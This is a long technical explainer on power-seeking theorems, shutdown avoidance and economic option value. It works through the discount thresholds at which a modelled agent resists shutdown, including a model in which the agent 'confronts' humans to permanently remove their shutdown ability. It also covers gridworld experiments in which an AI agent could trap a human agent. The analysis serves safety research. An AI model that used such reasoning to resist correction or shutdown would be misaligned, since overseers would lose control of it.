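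At the other extreme, a patient robot settles in the hall only if the hall has the highest reward of all 106 states where it could remain. For the other 105 in 106 reward functions, it leaves, giving up its POWER to collect a higher reward elsewhere.

### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER on larger maps in experiments supported by Simon Suo. The maps were *gridworlds*, in which each open cell is a state and the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. Harris drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and found the optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from those of its neighbours. He averaged the results over many reward functions and varied γ from 0.01 to 0.99.

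In a maze at γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All junctions had roughly the same POWER, wherever they were in the maze. The theorem for γ = 0 implies this pattern. Counting the cell itself, a dead end has two immediate successors, a corridor cell three and a three-way junction four, so their POWER at γ = 0 is 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively.

Harris then compared two junctions with the same number of exits. From the first, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner of the maze. From the second, it can reach any cell in at most 7 steps. At γ = 0.01 this difference is irrelevant, because even a reward 7 steps away has a weight of only 10⁻¹⁴. At γ = 0.99 the weights are 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.93 at 7, and the second junction had more POWER. As γ rose, the highest POWER became concentrated in a small group of cells near the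 centre of the maze. On an irregular grid with 220 cells, POWER again depended mainly on local features at γ = 0.1 and on the overall layout at γ = 0.99.

Harris describes this as instrumental value concentrating in fewer and fewer states, and suggests that far-sighted agents might compete for the same places, though he adds that experiments with a single agent can't establish this. The word "concentrating" could mislead, because it refers to the relative ranking of cells, and his heat maps rescale their colours for each discount factor. Turner and colleagues proved that when an agent can move between two states in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1. At γ = 1, every cell has the same POWER, because the agent can reach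 each cell from every other.

In a maze with no irreversible moves, position matters over longer distances as the agent becomes more patient, but the differences between positions shrink. The large differences that remain at γ = 1 on other maps come from choices the agent can't undo. Harris's maze has none, although he told a commenter that adding a "death" state would be an interesting experiment.

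He also expected POWER to rise and then fall along the path of an agent pursuing one goal, because the agent would first move towards a junction useful for many goals and then away from it towards its own goal. He offered this as a hypothesis that researchers could test on the same grids. The patient robot's departure from the hall fits this hypothesis.

In later experiments, Harris placed two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI system. He compared which joint positions were useful to each across many possible goals. Forbidding the agents from occupying the same cell made their instrumental preferences more aligned if they were short-sighted and more opposed if they were far-sighted.

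In one case involving a dead-end corridor, the AI agent benefited from being able to stand at the entrance and trap the other agent inside, once the agents were far-sighted enough. Standing there would have reduced its own options, and in the case Harris described it preferred to keep them, though being able to trap the other agent was still valuable to it. These experiments concern how useful positions are across goals, so they don't show how often an agent with a particular goal would trap another.

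### How the distribution of rewards changes the result

Even when rewards are IID, whether a tendency exists at a given γ can also depend on the reward distribution. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a fork where each branch has only one ending. One branch leads straight to a terminal state. The other passes through an extra state first, so its average reward combines two random draws, with weights 1−γ and γ. If rewards are uniform, each branch is optimal with probability 1/2 at every γ.

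If high rewards are more common than low ones, the odds are no longer even. Turner and colleagues give a probability of (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20 for one of the branches. This is 1/2 at both γ = 0 and γ = 1, and peaks at 0.5375 when γ = 0.5. So the preference vanishes at both extremes and is strongest for a moderately patient agent.

The paper assigns this probability to the branch with the extra state, for a distribution in which a reward is below *x* with probability *x*². Both details appear to be mistakes. Reworking the example gives the same formula, but for the direct branch and with *x*³ in place of *x*². With *x*², the direct branch is still more likely, with probability 1/2 + γ(1−γ)/9.

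When most rewards are high and a few are very low, a typical draw is above the average. A mixture of two draws tends to be closer to the average, so a single draw beats it more than half the time. If instead most rewards are low and a few are very high, the mixture beats the single draw more than half the time, and the branch with the extra state becomes the more likely choice. The favoured branch can therefore change with the reward distribution even when the map and the discount factor stay the same.

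The result at γ = 0 depends on a different feature of the reward distribution. Its proof requires near-ties between immediate rewards to become rare as the gap that counts as a near-tie shrinks, which is true if rewards are continuously distributed. If many states have exactly the same reward, ties stay common, and at any γ above 0 the agent chooses between tied options based on later rewards.

Turner and colleagues also give an example of this. At another fork, one branch leads straight to a terminal state, and the other leads through one state to a choice of two terminal states. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the branch with two terminal states is optimal with probability (3+γ)/6, which falls to 1/2 as γ approaches 0. If each reward is instead either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ties are split equally among the tied routes, the probability is 14/24, or about 58%, at every γ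 between 0 and 1, so it doesn't fall as the agent becomes more short-sighted.

Rewards for designed tasks often resemble the second case more than the first, because most states get a reward of 0. If the original robot gets a reward of 1 at the window and 0 everywhere else, shutdown and the desk give it the same immediate reward, so it walks to the window at γ = 0.01 just as it does at γ = 0.99.

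## The value of keeping options open in economics

Economists have their own theory of keeping options open for decisions like building a dam or opening a factory, where the investor can't undo the choice but will know more about its consequences later. In this theory, a more patient investor may wait longer or commit sooner, depending on what delay costs and how long a mistake lasts.

### Deciding before or after the news arrives

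Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied the choice between preserving and developing land when nobody yet knows how valuable the preserved land will be. Suppose that next year developing a valley will be worth 8 and preserving it will be worth either 2 or 12, with equal probability. Someone who has to decide now compares 8 with an average of 7 and develops. Someone who can decide after learning the value gets 8 in one case and 12 in the other, an average of 10. The gain from deciding later is 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this gain in a general form:

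option value = average of (best choice in each case) − (best choice on average)

Option value is never negative, because a person who decides later can always make the choice they would have made earlier. But a positive option value isn't enough to justify waiting. If developing the valley would also earn 3 this year, and preserving it would earn nothing, waiting gains 2 in option value but loses 3 in earnings.

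The information must also arrive without anyone developing the valley. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's case information comes with time, whatever the decision. If an investor can learn a project's cost only by starting it, uncertainty can be a reason to build the first phase early.

In 1979 David Kreps studied flexibility through people's preferences among menus, which are sets of things to choose from later. A person who is unsure of their future tastes may prefer a longer menu even if an item on the shorter one looks best today. Kreps showed that if such preferences meet certain conditions, the person ranks menus as if they scored each one by finding the value of its best item under each possible future taste and adding up those values.

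### Dixit and Pindyck's factory

The standard teaching example comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A factory costs 1,600, makes one widget a year forever and has no running costs. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will go to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The investor can build now or wait a year to see the price, but can't get the money back after building.

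At a discount rate of r, an income of 200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 200/r today. If r is 10%, that is 2,000, so building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600. By the usual rule of investing whenever the expected net value is positive, the investor should build.

If the investor waits and builds only at the higher price, half the time they get nothing. The other half, they collect 300 a year starting next year, worth 3,000 today, and make a single payment of 1,600 next year, which costs 1,455 today. The net gain in that case is 1,545, so waiting is worth half that on average, or about 773, which is 173 more than building now.

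The net gain of 173 from waiting has three parts. Waiting loses the first year's income of 200. It saves 145 because the investor pays for the factory a year later. It also lets the investor avoid building a factory that would earn only 100 a year, which is worth 227 on average.

Economists have used "option value" for both the 173 and the 227. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. Dixit and Pindyck's value, 173, is the gain from being able to wait, compared with having to build now or never. Arrow and Fisher's value, 227, is what someone who is going to wait anyway gains from learning the price. Without that information, waiting is worth only 545, as *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates. Later work showed that the two values are equal only in special cases, contrary to Fisher's 1997 argument that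 they were the same.

Raising the highest possible price does not make waiting more attractive. If the higher price were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 and waiting 1,273, and the difference would still be 173, because the investor would own the factory after a price rise whether they built now or waited. Only the size of the possible fall affects how high today's price must be for the investor to build at once. In *TIØ 1*, lecture notes that work through the factory example, Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and credits it to Ben Bernanke.

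### The same factory at other discount rates

The textbook example uses a rate of 10%. The results for other rates in the table below are new calculations from the same prices and costs. The last column is Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the gain from being able to wait.

| Discount rate r | Discount factor γ | Build now | Wait, then decide | Best choice | Gain from being able to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
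| 5% | 0.952 | 2,600 | 2,476 | Build now | 0 |
| 7.6% | 0.929 | 1,226 | 1,226 | Either | 0 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 600 | 773 | Wait | 173 |
| 14.3% | 0.875 | 0 | 350 | Wait | 350 |
| 20% | 0.833 | −400 | 83 | Wait | 83 |
| 25% | 0.800 | −600 | 0 | Never build | 0 |

At a discount rate of 5%, even 100 a year forever is worth more than the factory costs. The investor would build at either price, so learning the price can't change the decision. Waiting then loses 200 of income and saves only 76 by delaying the payment. The investor would also build at either price at any other rate below 6.7%. Between 6.7% and 7.6%, learning the price could change the decision, but it isn't worth a year's lost income.

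As the rate rises further, building at the lower price becomes a bigger mistake and delaying the payment saves more, so the gain from being able to wait increases. It peaks at 350 when the rate is 14.3%. Above that rate, an investor who had to build now or never wouldn't build, so the gain from being able to wait is the whole value of the opportunity. That value shrinks as future income counts for less, and reaches zero at about 23%, when even a price of 300 no longer justifies the cost.

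Flexibility is therefore worth most to a moderately impatient investor. A very patient one builds at once, and a very impatient one never builds.

### Mistakes that go on costing money

The patient investor builds at once partly because no outcome is bad enough to justify waiting. Suppose instead that the price will go to either 450 or −50, and that the owner must keep the factory running even at a loss. The average price is still 200, so building now is worth the same as before. But waiting now lets the investor avoid an endless loss. The gain from being able to wait rises with the investor's patience, from 923 at a discount rate of 10% to 1,138 at 5% and 3,108 at 1%.

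Environmental decisions are often more like this second factory. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) opens with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park that would permanently damage the park's ecology. Delaying the canal loses some years of its benefits, whereas building it by mistake harms the park in every later year. If the annual loss from a mistake exceeds the canal's annual benefit, a sufficiently patient planner waits for any news that could show the canal to be a mistake.

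### A threshold when the value keeps changing

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after one year, but McDonald and Siegel solved a version in which it never does. A project would be worth V if the investor built it today, and building it costs a fixed amount I. V grows at an average rate α but fluctuates randomly around this trend, with a volatility of σ per year. The investor can wait as long as they like before building.

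The best plan is to build as soon as V reaches some threshold V*. A higher threshold means a larger profit, V* − I, but a longer wait. If V is now below the threshold, the average discount applied to that profit is (V/V*)^β, where β is the solution above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0,

or, written out,

β = ½ − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²).

A large β means that each rise in the threshold costs the investor a lot in delay. The opportunity is worth (V* − I)(V/V*)^β, and choosing V* to make this as large as possible gives

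V* = β/(β − 1) × I.

If α is 0, σ is 20% and r is 4%, then β is 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If the project is worth its cost today, building it now gains the investor nothing, but the right to build it later is worth a quarter of the cost. The formula requires r to be above α. Otherwise the project's value grows at least as fast as the investor discounts it, and the investor always has a reason to wait longer.

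A higher discount rate can raise or lower this threshold, depending on what else changes. The discount rate r is the sum of the growth rate α and the *payout rate* δ, the income the project would pay its owner each year as a share of its value. If r rises, at least one of the other two must rise. The table shows both cases, again at a volatility of 20%.

| Discount rate r | V*/I with growth fixed at 0 | V*/I with payout fixed at 4% |
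|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.62 | 1.71 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8% | 1.64 | 2.78 |

If the growth rate is fixed, a higher discount rate means a higher payout rate. An investor who waits then gives up more income relative to the project's value, so the threshold for investing falls. If the payout rate is fixed, a higher discount rate means that the project's value grows faster. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that the threshold then rises, because waiting reduces the present value of the building cost without reducing the present value of the project.

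Financial option pricing usually holds the payout rate fixed when interest rates change, because a share's dividend rate need not change with them. McDonald and Siegel thought it more natural to let the payout rate change for investment projects. Their choice is also closer to the power-seeking theorems, which vary the discount factor while keeping the environment fixed.

Even with growth fixed, a patient investor can have a higher threshold and still build earlier, because V is itself a present value and rises when the discount rate falls. If growth is 0, V is the project's current yearly income divided by r. The investor in the table therefore builds when that income reaches 5.2% of the cost at a discount rate of 2%, 8% at 4% and 13.1% at 8%.

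### Investment that rises and then falls with the interest rate

Chetty (2007) found in *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment* that if firms can learn by waiting, investment can rise and then fall as the interest rate increases. The textbook prediction, by contrast, is that higher interest rates reduce investment because fewer projects are worth their cost.

In the working paper, *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment* (2004), each firm can build a plant now or wait for a signal about demand. It builds now only if the plant is profitable on average and the interest rate is higher than the percentage by which waiting would increase expected profit. A higher interest rate makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier.

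In Chetty's illustration, a plant costs 100 and brings in 140 one period later if demand is good or 80 if it is bad. His firms get an imperfect signal, but the effect is easier to calculate if waiting one period reveals demand with certainty. At an interest rate of zero, waiting costs nothing, so every firm with any doubt waits. At 5%, a firm builds now if it puts the probability of good demand above about 94%. This cutoff falls to about 91% at 13%, so more firms build now, and then rises to 96% at 30%. At 40%, the plant is not profitable even if demand is good. If firms' estimates of the probability are spread evenly between 0 and 1, immediate investment is highest at an interest rate of about 13%.

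The most patient firms in Chetty's model wait, whereas the most patient investor in Dixit and Pindyck's factory example builds at once. One reason is that Chetty's plant runs for a fixed number of periods once built, so a delay postpones its income without losing any, while the factory's owner loses a year's income for good. The other is that Chetty's plant loses money when demand is bad, however low the interest rate is.

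Chetty also considers costs of delay that don't depend on the interest rate, such as research expenses and the arrival of competitors. These lead the most confident firms to build even when the interest rate is zero, but if the costs are small, investment still rises at first as the rate increases from zero. He cites evidence that firms in industries from mining to real estate change the timing of their investments when interest rates change, but acknowledges that this doesn't establish how much the effect matters for total investment.

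### Option value and POWER

POWER is an agent's best achievable value, averaged over many reward functions. It has the same form as the first part of Fisher's formula and Kreps's way of ranking menus. All three take the value of the best choice in each possible case and then combine those values.

Option value also subtracts what one could get by choosing before knowing which case is true. POWER doesn't, so even a dead end has positive POWER if its average reward is positive. For the four-state robot with random rewards between 0 and 1, entering the room is worth 1/2 + γ/6 per step on average. If the robot had to choose between the desk and the window without knowing their rewards, it would average 1/2. Subtracting this leaves an option value of γ/6, which increases steadily with patience.

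For the factory, the gain from being able to wait rises and then falls as the investor becomes more patient. A one-off cost of 1,600 matters less and less compared with an endless income, until building is never a mistake. The robot's rewards include no one-off cost. However patient the robot is, the desk is better than the window for half of the reward functions and worse for the other half.

A larger difference is that the investor doesn't know the future price and learns it by waiting, while the agent in the power-seeking theorems knows its reward function from the start. Only an observer who wants to predict the agent's behaviour is uncertain about the reward function.

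In the factory example, suppose that the investor already knows next year's price and the discount rate is 10%. If the price will be 300, building now is worth 1,600 and waiting is worth 1,545, so the investor builds at once. If the price will be 100, the investor never builds. An observer who doesn't know which price the investor expects would calculate an average value of 800, which is higher than the 773 that the uninformed investor gets by waiting. This average corresponds to POWER. It measures how valuable the opportunity is across the two cases, even though an investor who knows the price never delays a decision to keep the opportunity open.

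An agent in an MDP can still have a reason to wait if its environment involves chance. The original factory example can be written as an MDP whose state records the price and whether the investor has built. The investor knows the reward function, which is money, but not which way the price will move. At the start, the best choice is never to build if the discount factor γ is below 0.8125, to wait if it is between 0.8125 and about 0.929, and to build at once if it is higher. The Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore to make the irreversible investment immediately.

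Whether patience makes an investor favour flexibility therefore depends on the investment. A patient investor has more reason to wait if the factory could lose 50 a year forever, because they give great weight to an endless loss and little to one year's delay. Patience does not favour waiting for the original factory, where even the worse price eventually repays the cost.

In the theorems, by contrast, a patient agent usually moves towards a state with many options because the place it already prefers lies beyond that state. For instance, the patient robot in the hall leaves for a terminal state under nearly every reward function. If it had to wait in the hall to find out which states were rewarding, it would have the same reason as an investor to stay there until it knew.

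## How shutdown is modelled and how patient an agent must be to resist it

In the examples so far, the four-state robot collects its shutdown reward at every step after it shuts down. Turner and colleagues treat every terminal state this way. In other papers, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, or receives nothing after shutdown. This choice largely determines how patient an agent must be before it avoids shutdown.

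If the shutdown reward is *x* and the robot can shut down at the next step, the values are:

| Reward after shutdown | Value of shutting down | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* at every step forever | γ*x*/(1−γ) | 99*x* |
| *x* once | γ*x* | 0.99*x* |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A permanent reward suits a goal about the state of the world, which can stay satisfied after the agent has stopped. A one-off reward is like the final score of a game. A reward of zero suits an agent that collects reward only while it is running.

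### When shutdown pays forever

The symmetry argument swaps the rewards of shutdown and another state where the agent can stay. The swap works at any γ above 0 if the agent can reach both states equally soon, as with shutdown and the desk, but it can fail if the other state takes longer to reach.

Suppose the window has a reward of 1, shutdown has 0.95, and the start and the desk have 0. At γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 and walking to the window is worth 8.1, so the robot shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 9 and the window about 7.7, so the robot still shuts down.

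In general, suppose the agent can shut down at step 1 or reach the other state at step *d*. Waiting multiplies the other state's value by γ^(d−1). If the ratio of the two rewards is between γ^(d−1) and 1/γ^(d−1), shutdown beats staying in the other state both before and after the swap. When *d* is 2 or more, some rewards fall in this range for every γ below 1, so no such γ makes the swap work for every reward function. Turner and colleagues' general result about shutdown avoids this problem by using average reward, which does not depend on such delays.

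### When shutdown pays once

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) present a theorem about the goals that agents learn in training, in which the agent receives the shutdown reward once. They compare shutdown with *recurrent* states, which are states to which some policy is certain to return. For each recurrent state they define a discounted visit count, which is like the count in a visit distribution except that a visit at step 1 counts as 1 instead of γ. If moves involve chance, they use the average count.

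Shutdown has a count of 1, because the agent visits it once, at step 1. If the agent reaches another state at step *d* and stays there, that state's count is

γ^(d−1) + γ^d + γ^(d+1) + … = γ^(d−1)/(1−γ).

The swap works whenever this count, V, is above 1. To see why, let *x* be the shutdown reward and *y* the other state's reward, and suppose that no reward is negative. If shutdown is strictly best, *x* must be greater than V*y*, and therefore greater than *y*. After the swap, the other state is worth at least V*x*, while shutdown is worth only *y*, so surviving is better. (Both sides also carry a factor of γ, which cancels.)

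The condition γ^(d−1)/(1−γ) > 1 gives the following thresholds, which are new calculations from Krakovna and Kramar's definition.

| Step at which the agent reaches the state | γ must be above | 1/(1−γ) at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 step |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 10 | 0.824 | 5.7 steps |
| 100 | 0.966 | 30 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 191 steps |

An agent that looks about 30 steps ahead can have a reason to avoid shutdown to reach a state 100 steps away. One visit to that state has a weight of only about 0.03, but the agent collects the state's reward at every later step, while it receives the shutdown reward only once.

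The threshold is higher if the agent can't stay in the state. If it arrives at step 10 and can then return only every 10 steps, γ must be above about 0.930 instead of 0.824.

As γ rises, more states pass the threshold. Suppose a corridor has 100 places where the robot can stop, one at each step. At γ = 0.5, only the first place has a visit count above 1. At γ = 0.9 the first 22 do, and at γ = 0.99 all 100 do. If *n* states pass, each reward function that favours shutdown has *n* different counterparts that favour surviving, so shutdown can be strictly best for at most 1 in *n* + 1 of the reward functions with a strict preference. This limit is 1 in 2 at γ = 0.5, 1 in 23 at γ = 0.9 and 1 in 101 at γ = 0.99.

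But some of this effect comes from giving the shutdown reward only once, rather than from the robot keeping its options open. Receiving *x* once is equivalent to receiving (1−γ)*x* at every step forever, so raising γ also shrinks shutdown's reward relative to every other state's. Suppose we remove the window from the robot's map, leaving a choice between shutdown and staying at the desk forever. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the two are equally likely to be best at every γ if the shutdown reward repeats forever. If it is given only once, the robot avoids shutdown with probability (1+γ)/2, or 95% at γ = 0.9, even though the desk offers no further choices.

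### Positive and negative rewards

The requirement that no reward is negative also matters. With a permanent shutdown reward, adding the same amount to every state's reward raises every policy's total equally, so the optimal policy doesn't change. With a one-off reward, an agent stops collecting the added amount once it has shut down, so raising all rewards favours survival and lowering them favours shutdown.

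The table below gives the probability that the original four-state robot does best by entering the room. The rewards are independent and uniform over the range shown. The probabilities are new calculations.

| Discount factor γ | Shutdown pays forever, either range | Shutdown pays once, rewards from 0 to 1 | Shutdown pays once, rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 56.8% | 46.5% |
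| 0.5 | 58.3% | 87.5% | 29.2% |
| 0.9 | 65.0% | 99.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 99.997% | 0.7% |

In the last column, a more patient robot is more likely to shut down because it gives more weight to the endless losses from staying on. It has the same options as before, but it can use them only to reduce those losses.

### When shutdown pays nothing

If shutdown gives zero reward and no other reward is negative, an agent that can resist without losing reward never does worse by surviving, because its discounted total is at least 0 and shutting down is worth exactly 0. If it can reach a state with positive reward, surviving is strictly better at every γ above 0, however patient the agent is. This result doesn't require counting reward functions or comparing options.

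Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, models shutdown as an "off" action that leads to a state the agent can't leave and that gives 0 reward forever. He uses this model to argue that maximising a single discounted reward can't guarantee *corrigibility*, which roughly means accepting shutdown and correction. He states the result for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and his model also includes disastrous states that give a positive reward.

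When rewards can have either sign, patience matters again. If the robot's rewards are uniform between −1 and 1 and shutdown gives 0, entering the room is optimal with probability 51% at γ = 0.1 and 74% at γ = 0.9. The limit as γ approaches 1 is 75%, because a patient robot enters unless the desk and the window both have negative rewards. If every reward is negative, the robot shuts down at every γ above 0.

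### Adding a cost of resistance

Resisting shutdown usually means giving up some reward now, and a short-sighted agent may not value later reward enough to do that. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how patient an agent must be for resistance to be worthwhile. In his model, the agent earns a reward of *r* at each step while it runs, and nothing after shutdown. Humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step, unless it *confronts* them, which permanently removes their ability to do so. Confrontation always succeeds and reduces the agent's total reward by a one-off amount C.

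An agent that never confronts has a probability of (1−p)^t of still running after *t* steps. The two choices are therefore worth

never confront: r/(1 − γ(1−p))

confront now: −C + γr/(1−γ).

Saklakov compares only these two policies because the agent faces the same situation at every step, so if confronting is worthwhile later, it is already worthwhile now.

When C is 0, the two values are equal if (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The solution below 1 is

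γ* = (1 − √p)/(1 − p),

which simplifies to 1/(1+√p). If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, the agent confronts when γ is above about 0.909. Even if shutdown at the next step is certain, γ must be above 0.5. This is the same threshold as for a state at step 2 when shutdown pays once, because in both cases the agent gives up one reward now for a reward at every step from the next one onwards.

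Confronting requires some patience even when C is 0, because the agent earns nothing during the step in which it confronts and so gives up *r*. If it could keep earning *r* during that step, confronting would be better at every γ above 0.

With this lost reward counted as part of the cost, the agent confronts if

C + r < rγp / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−p))].

The right-hand side is the value of removing the risk of shutdown. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because an agent that never confronts runs for only 1/*p* steps on average, while one that confronts runs forever.

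In Saklakov's main numerical case, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 1%, and the maximum acceptable C is 48.75 steps' worth of reward. The other figures in this table are new calculations for the same *p*. In the last column, confrontation fails half the time, and failure means immediate shutdown.

| Discount factor γ | Highest acceptable C, success certain | Highest acceptable C, success half the time |
|---|---|---|
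| 0.9 | never confronts | never confronts |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | never confronts |
| 0.99 | 48.75 | never confronts |
| 0.999 | 908 | 409 |

The assumption that confrontation always succeeds therefore matters a great deal. If it succeeded only half the time, the agent in Saklakov's main case would not confront even at C = 0, where the discount factor threshold rises from 0.909 to 0.990. A sufficiently patient agent still confronts if it has any nonzero chance of success.

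The model also assumes that the risk of shutdown never goes away. If humans could shut the agent down only at the next step, with probability *p*, the threshold at C = 0 would be 1/(1+*p*). For a 1% risk, the threshold is also about 0.990.

Saklakov represents an aligned agent by making C so large that confronting is never worthwhile. But for any fixed C, a high enough γ makes the agent confront. For example, when *p* is 1%, a penalty worth 1,000 steps of reward stops working at about γ = 0.9991. He also mentions making the reward after a takeover very negative, which deters agents at every γ if the loss continues at every later step. If the shutdown state gave the agent *r* at every step, it would have no reason to confront, however patient it was.

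These thresholds apply to an agent with one particular reward function. Saklakov also says Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for "almost all" reward functions, which overstates their result. They proved it for most reward functions, and on the four-state map even a very patient robot shuts down for a third of reward functions.

### Patience without a discount factor

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a more general result about the cost of resisting. He considers an agent with a shutdown button and asks whether it will pay to prevent or cause the pressing of that button. He represents each possible future as a list of numbers, called utilities, that measure how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. The list ends if the agent shuts down. The theorem has five premises:

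- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It is indifferent between two futures with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Its preferences are complete, so for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It is patient in at least some cases, meaning that it will accept less utility at an earlier step to get more at a later one.

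Suppose such an agent prefers some future in which it keeps running to one in which it shuts down. Because it is patient, it would give up some utility early in that future for a large enough gain later. By transitivity, it prefers this altered future to shutting down, so it will give up early utility to keep running. If it instead prefers to shut down, a similar argument shows that it will give up early utility to bring shutdown about. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. The more patient it is, the more early utility it will give up for the same later gain.

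Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it prefers finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1, and is indifferent between shutting down and running for one more step without finding anything. It will then give up 50 facts at step 1 so that it can avoid shutdown and find 101 at step 2. An agent with a constant discount factor γ makes this trade only if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts.

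Unlike the example, the theorem doesn't assume that shutdown is worth nothing to the agent, so its conclusion covers both preventing and causing shutdown. Which of these the agent favours depends on its other preferences, and how much it will sacrifice to bring that about depends on its patience.

One possible remedy is to train impatient agents by giving them less reward for later achievements. Thornley considers this promising, but an agent that neglects the future is less useful. It would also work only if humans could ensure that interfering with the button required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

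Another remedy is to drop completeness, so that the agent has no preference between futures of different lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this also makes agents less useful. He discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to make short and long games equally likely. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but one of these agents presses it only half the time. The loss can be arbitrarily large if the longer game offers enough coins.

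Thorstad mainly objects to a different theorem in Thornley's paper, one that doesn't involve patience. It shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and that an agent which respects human preferences may also care about obeying the request.

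If a request convinces the agent that shutting down would be better, Thornley's result about patience still applies, but a more patient agent will now give up more to make sure it shuts down. If the agent merely dislikes disobeying, that dislike is one more reason not to resist, and a patient enough agent might resist anyway. Thornley argues that nobody can yet be confident that training would make this dislike strong or general enough. Thorstad answers that this is a serious worry only if the agent otherwise cares so little about human preferences that it would cause a catastrophe after people had urgently asked it to stop. Thorstad adds that Thornley hasn't shown this to be likely.

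## From optimal agents to trained agents

The robot in the earlier examples always finds the best policy for its reward function. A trained system may miss some of its options, settle for an acceptable result, or learn a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Later theorems relax the assumption of optimality in different ways, and the role of the discount factor γ varies among them.

### POWER when the agent misses some options

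POWER averages the value of the best policy over many reward functions, even if no real agent could find that policy. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also considers POWER for suboptimal agents. One definition replaces the best policy with the best one the agent can find, so two agents in the same state can have different POWER.

The showroom described earlier has five exits, each leading to a different terminal state. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 5/6 at every γ. For a robot that has found only three of the exits, the showroom's POWER is 3/4. If a gallery has four exits and the robot knows them all, the gallery's POWER is 4/5. The showroom therefore gives more POWER than the gallery to a robot that knows all five of the showroom's exits, but less to one that knows only three.

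Not knowing how to reach some options can also cancel the effect of patience. In the earlier fork, state A leads through a corridor to three terminal states, and state B leads immediately to two. The table gives A's POWER when the robot knows how to reach only some of A's three terminal states. B's POWER is 2/3 in every case. These calculations are new.

| Endings the robot can find beyond the corridor | POWER of A | A has more POWER than B when |
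|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | never |
| 2 | 1/2 + γ/6 | never |
| 3 | 1/2 + γ/4 | γ is above 2/3 |

With two known endings, A matches B only in the limit as γ approaches 1. A patient robot gains from distant options only if it can find them.

### Retargetable decision procedures

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal agent with any procedure that takes in numbers, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from shutdown to survival if a single fixed rearrangement of the numbers turns every case where shutdown is more likely into one where survival is more likely.

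Their main theorem covers procedures with several rearrangements of this kind. An *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that result from rearranging one reward function's values among the states. If *n* rearrangements all work, and no two ever produce the same reward function, then in every orbit, the reward functions that make survival more likely than shutdown are at least *n* times as numerous as those that make shutdown more likely.

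The proof is by counting. If *k* members of an orbit favour shutdown, each of the *n* rearrangements turns them into *k* different members that favour survival. These *n* sets don't overlap, so at least *nk* members favour survival. Of the members that favour either outcome, the share favouring survival is therefore at least *n*/(*n*+1). Turner and colleagues' 2021 results about "most" reward functions are the case *n* = 1, where this share is at least half. They had conjectured that larger sets of options would give stronger results.

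Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can either die to a ghost or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and the ghost has each utility in two of them. The table shows how likely Pac-Man is to survive under different decision rules.

| Decision rule | Ghost has 10 | Ghost has 5 | Ghost has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
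| Choose the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice: favour better outcomes, with some randomness | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 |
| Satisficing: choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

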